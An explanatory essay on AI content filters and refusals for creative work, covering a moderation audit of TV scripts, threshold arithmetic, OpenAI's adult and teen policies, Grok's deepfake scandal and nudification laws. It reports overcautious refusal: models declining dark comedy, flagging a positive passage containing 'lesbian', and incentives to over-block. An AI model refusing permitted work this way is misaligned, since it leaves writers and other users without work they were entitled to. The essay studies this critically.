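Refusals restrict writers more when they cover a subject instead of a name, because a writer can't describe a murder without mentioning one. Comedians interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) complained that language models wouldn't help with offensive or dark material. One thought the model had taken a request for dark humour as a sign of suicidal intent. Another argued that outside moderation is unnecessary because writers throw away anything they don't like.

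That argument works for a draft joke, which harms no one if the user discards it. It fails when the user is the one likely to do harm, or when making the material itself harms someone else. With a refusal, unlike a silently softened answer, users at least know they have reached a limit and can rephrase the request or use another tool.

### Running television scripts through a filter

The best-known measurement of an output check comes from Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from synopses of 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular American television shows. They then ran these scripts and 81 real ones through OpenAI's *moderation endpoint*, a separate model that scores text for categories such as violence, harassment and sexual content.

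The endpoint flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating for shows that may be unsuitable only for younger children. Violence was the main reason, and superhero shows such as *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* were among the shows with the most generated scripts flagged.

The real television scripts were about 20 times as long as GPT's, so comparing how often each kind was flagged doesn't show that GPT's were much tamer. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the prompt that Mahomed and colleagues chose produced 576 in a pilot test. If every 576-word passage of a real script had an independent 5.6% chance of triggering the filter, 69% of the full scripts would be flagged, even though 5.6% is well below the rate for the generated scripts. This calculation doesn't show that the generated scripts were more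 violent either, because fitting a whole episode into a couple of pages may have made them more eventful.

In late 2023, ChatGPT hid some flagged answers behind a red warning but left others visible with an orange one. The endpoint doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so ChatGPT might have hidden far fewer than 69% of the real scripts. Mahomed and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT would have blocked much of popular television, but their measurements don't support a claim that strong. The rates are also too old to describe current systems.

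Still, a warning alone can be a nuisance. In *Violation of content usage guidelines*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a writer working on a space western complains that an ordinary bar shootout and any death or injury kept triggering warnings.

The audit also found signs that the models were leaving out some content before the filter checked their output. The longest synopses described episodes scene by scene, and the endpoint flagged prompts containing them more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from those prompts. Real scripts also scored higher for sexual content than generated ones. Mahomed and colleagues suspect that the models avoided such content, although a 576-word script has to leave out most of a detailed plot anyway.

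If so, the distinction matters because a filter on finished output can reduce range less than a penalty during tuning. Suppose a model writes murder stories half the time and quiet stories half the time, and a filter blocks 40% of the murder stories and 2% of the quiet ones. Murder stories still make up 38% of those that get through. In the earlier example of the village murder and the lighthouse keeper, adding a harm score to the reward cut murders to 2% of stories, although none was harmful enough to block. The penalty has a larger effect because it lowers the reward for stories with even slightly higher estimated risk, while a filter ignores differences below its threshold.

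### Slurs, dialect and identity

The audit provides little evidence about slurs. Scores for hate were very low in both real and generated scripts. Mahomed and colleagues say this could mean either that television contains little hate speech or that the endpoint was poor at recognising it. The animated shows did score highly for harassment, but they included *The Simpsons* and *South Park*, where much of the humour comes from insults.

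A drama about segregation may need a racist sheriff to say racist things. A filter that scores his lines alone cannot distinguish the character's opinion from the writer's. Even with the whole scene, it would have to detect that the story condemns him or leaves the audience to do so.

Filters can also flag harmless text by or about the groups that abuse targets. Mahomed and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors wrongly flagged African-American English and text about marginalised groups. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that an early OpenAI filter for GPT-3 gave an unsafe-content warning for an entirely positive passage containing the word "lesbian". Such a filter removes ordinary stories about the people it is partly meant to protect. The comparison of identities in Mahomed and colleagues' own audit was inconclusive because too few episodes carried each label.

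### How sure a filter should be

Suppose a filter estimates that a piece of content has probability $p$ of being harmful. Letting a harmful item through costs $H$, and blocking an acceptable one costs $C$. Blocking is the better choice when $pH > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If blocking acceptable content is as bad as allowing harmful content, the filter should block anything more likely to be harmful than not. If allowing harmful content is 99 times as bad, the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of harm, and up to 99% of the items it blocks near that threshold will be acceptable.

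Mahomed and colleagues worked out the thresholds in OpenAI's endpoint by comparing thousands of scores with the resulting flags. The last column below shows how bad a miss would have to be, relative to a wrongful block, to justify each threshold.

| Category | Score needed for a flag | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Harassment | 0.42 | 1.4 |
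| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Instructions for self-harm | about 0.01 | 70 to 110 |

The last column is accurate only if the scores are true probabilities, which they probably aren't. OpenAI surely doesn't consider sexual content involving a child only three times as bad as a wrongly blocked scene. The order is more informative. The endpoint needed stronger evidence to flag violence than to flag most other categories, but violence still caused the most flags because television has so much of it.

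Even a fairly accurate filter may block more acceptable requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 95 harmful ones and 1,998 acceptable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 95 would have caused.

### Who pays for each kind of mistake

When a model wrongly refuses a request, the user usually loses a little time or a scene. These losses add up over millions of users and fall unevenly. A crime writer may reach the limit every day, while a children's author will rarely notice it. The loss can be greater for people who need to discuss painful subjects. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran transcripts of real therapy sessions through filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and warned that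 such filters may limit models built to act as therapists.

When a tool allows something it should have refused, the person harmed is often someone who never used it. The clearest case is a *deepfake*, a realistic fake of a real person. According to EUobserver's opinion article *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?*, more than 90% of deepfake videos are sexual and almost all target women, and thousands of young women in South Korea deleted their social media accounts for fear of becoming victims. A tool that lets its users make anything can therefore leave other people less free to speak and show themselves, so even someone who cares only about expression has a reason to restrict it.

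A stabbing in a novel injures nobody, so the argument for blocking invented violence has to rest on its effect on the reader or on a practical detail that someone could copy. A scene that is fine for an adult may be wrong for a 13-year-old, and a general-purpose chatbot serves both.

A harmful output can bring a company a lawsuit and a week of bad press, while a crime writer who gives up because of refusals costs it one subscription at most. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore refuse more requests than a society that also counted the lost stories would.

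### OpenAI's moves in both directions

OpenAI loosened several rules in 2025. In its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, it allowed erotica and extreme gore only in appropriate contexts, which can include historical or creative ones. In March, it relaxed its image rules to allow more pictures of public figures and replaced some blanket refusals with a narrower focus on real-world harm.

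In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults generate erotica in ChatGPT. The company's advisers on well-being unanimously objected at a meeting in January 2026, according to *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the feature. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not images, voice or video.

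To give adults content that minors can't have, a company has to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages at one point classified 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would have exposed up to 12 million of them to adult content. OpenAI could reduce this number by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then treat more adults as children. Checking identity documents would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but it would reduce users' privacy, and many people would refuse to show identification to generate a love scene.

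OpenAI put the mode on indefinite hold in March 2026. Thubron (2026) reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company's stated reason was a shift towards business products. Investors had also worried about the mode. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Meanwhile, in August 2026, the company launched a version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 with stricter rules on violence, self-harm and sexual or graphic content. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) took this as an admission that OpenAI knows the adult version is harmful and could fix it. That doesn't follow for fiction, because a restriction can protect a child and still be unreasonable for an adult. A more serious problem is that the teen limits may not work. In October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe"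 Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that they didn't perform as promised in tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families.

### Grok and the laws against nudification

The case for caution became much stronger in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, filled the social network X with fake pictures of real people undressed, some of them minors. Grok had a reputation for loose guardrails and offered a "Spicy" mode. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the number of non-consensual images in the millions. Some regions banned the tool, and xAI had to change it.

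Britain had already announced plans in December 2025 to outlaw making and distributing *nudification* tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nudes (Geo News, *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*). The European Union then amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual or intimate material of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

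According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, the ban covers a system if its purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The ban can therefore cover a general image generator that isn't advertised for any sexual use.

The ban leaves more room for art than a rule against nudity would. Entrevue reports that it covers realistic depictions of identifiable people and doesn't affect legal nudity. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an alteration doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of someone's intimate parts nor changes the sexual activity shown. A painter could therefore generate a nude of an imaginary person, and a photographer could adjust the lighting in a consensual nude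 photograph.

This is close to what the human-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch had asked for. In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for the organisation in April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but wanted it to exclude invented people and consensual nudity. They also wanted art and satire exempted from the rule that tools must obtain the consent of the people depicted. They argued that developers with reasonable safeguards shouldn't be liable when someone else removes them from an open model.

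The penalties could still lead providers to block more than the law requires. A single serious failure might cost a company billions, while refusing a life drawing costs it almost nothing. By the threshold formula, such a company should block pictures with even a small chance of breaking the law. A clear standard for adequate safeguards would reduce that incentive, because a provider that met it could allow everything else. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Kitson (2026) mentions two safeguards in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, safe prompt design and abuse detection, and neither requires a developer to remove every nude from the training data.

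Minnesota has a similar law against using AI to turn a real person's picture into a sexual image. xAI sued to block it, calling it an overbroad ban on speech and "the tools of visual expression", though the company says it already prohibits such images (FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* (2026)). In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, citing the public interest, xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm (CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). That ruling does not settle whether the law violates the First Amendment.

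### Whether better tools would end the trade-off

Two companies can reach the same level of safety while losing very different amounts of range. Suppose a filter's scores for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and the filter must catch 95% of the harmful ones. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the filter will also block 36% of harmless requests. At three standard deviations it blocks 9%, and at four only 1%. Lowering the blocking threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, while a better filter can reduce both kinds of error.

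Measuring that improvement requires testing for both over-refusal and harmful output, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing nothing and on the second by refusing everything. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image models, therefore includes both harmless prompts that look risky and related prompts that are harmful. However, it uses a language model to select the harmless prompts. If that model is too cautious, it will discard some acceptable borderline prompts, which are the most likely to reveal over-refusal. Counting refusals also misses cases where the image model produces a picture but leaves out something the prompt asked for, such as blood.

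Some of the trade-off arises because filters detect the wrong thing. Nudity is a poor sign of abuse, since most nudes harm nobody and a fake can humiliate someone who is still partly dressed. Checking whether a request involves a real person's photograph would stop most nudification without blocking nudes of invented people. Similarly, a filter for violent fiction could look for working instructions instead of blood, since a thriller rarely needs the exact dose of a poison.

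Better detection can't help when the harm depends on facts the output doesn't show. An explicit scene has the same words whether an adult or a child asked for it. A nude picture of an identifiable actor may be a film poster she consented to, or it may violate her privacy. In these cases, a company needs to know the user's age or have proof of the actor's consent, and users who can't or won't provide this lose acceptable material too.
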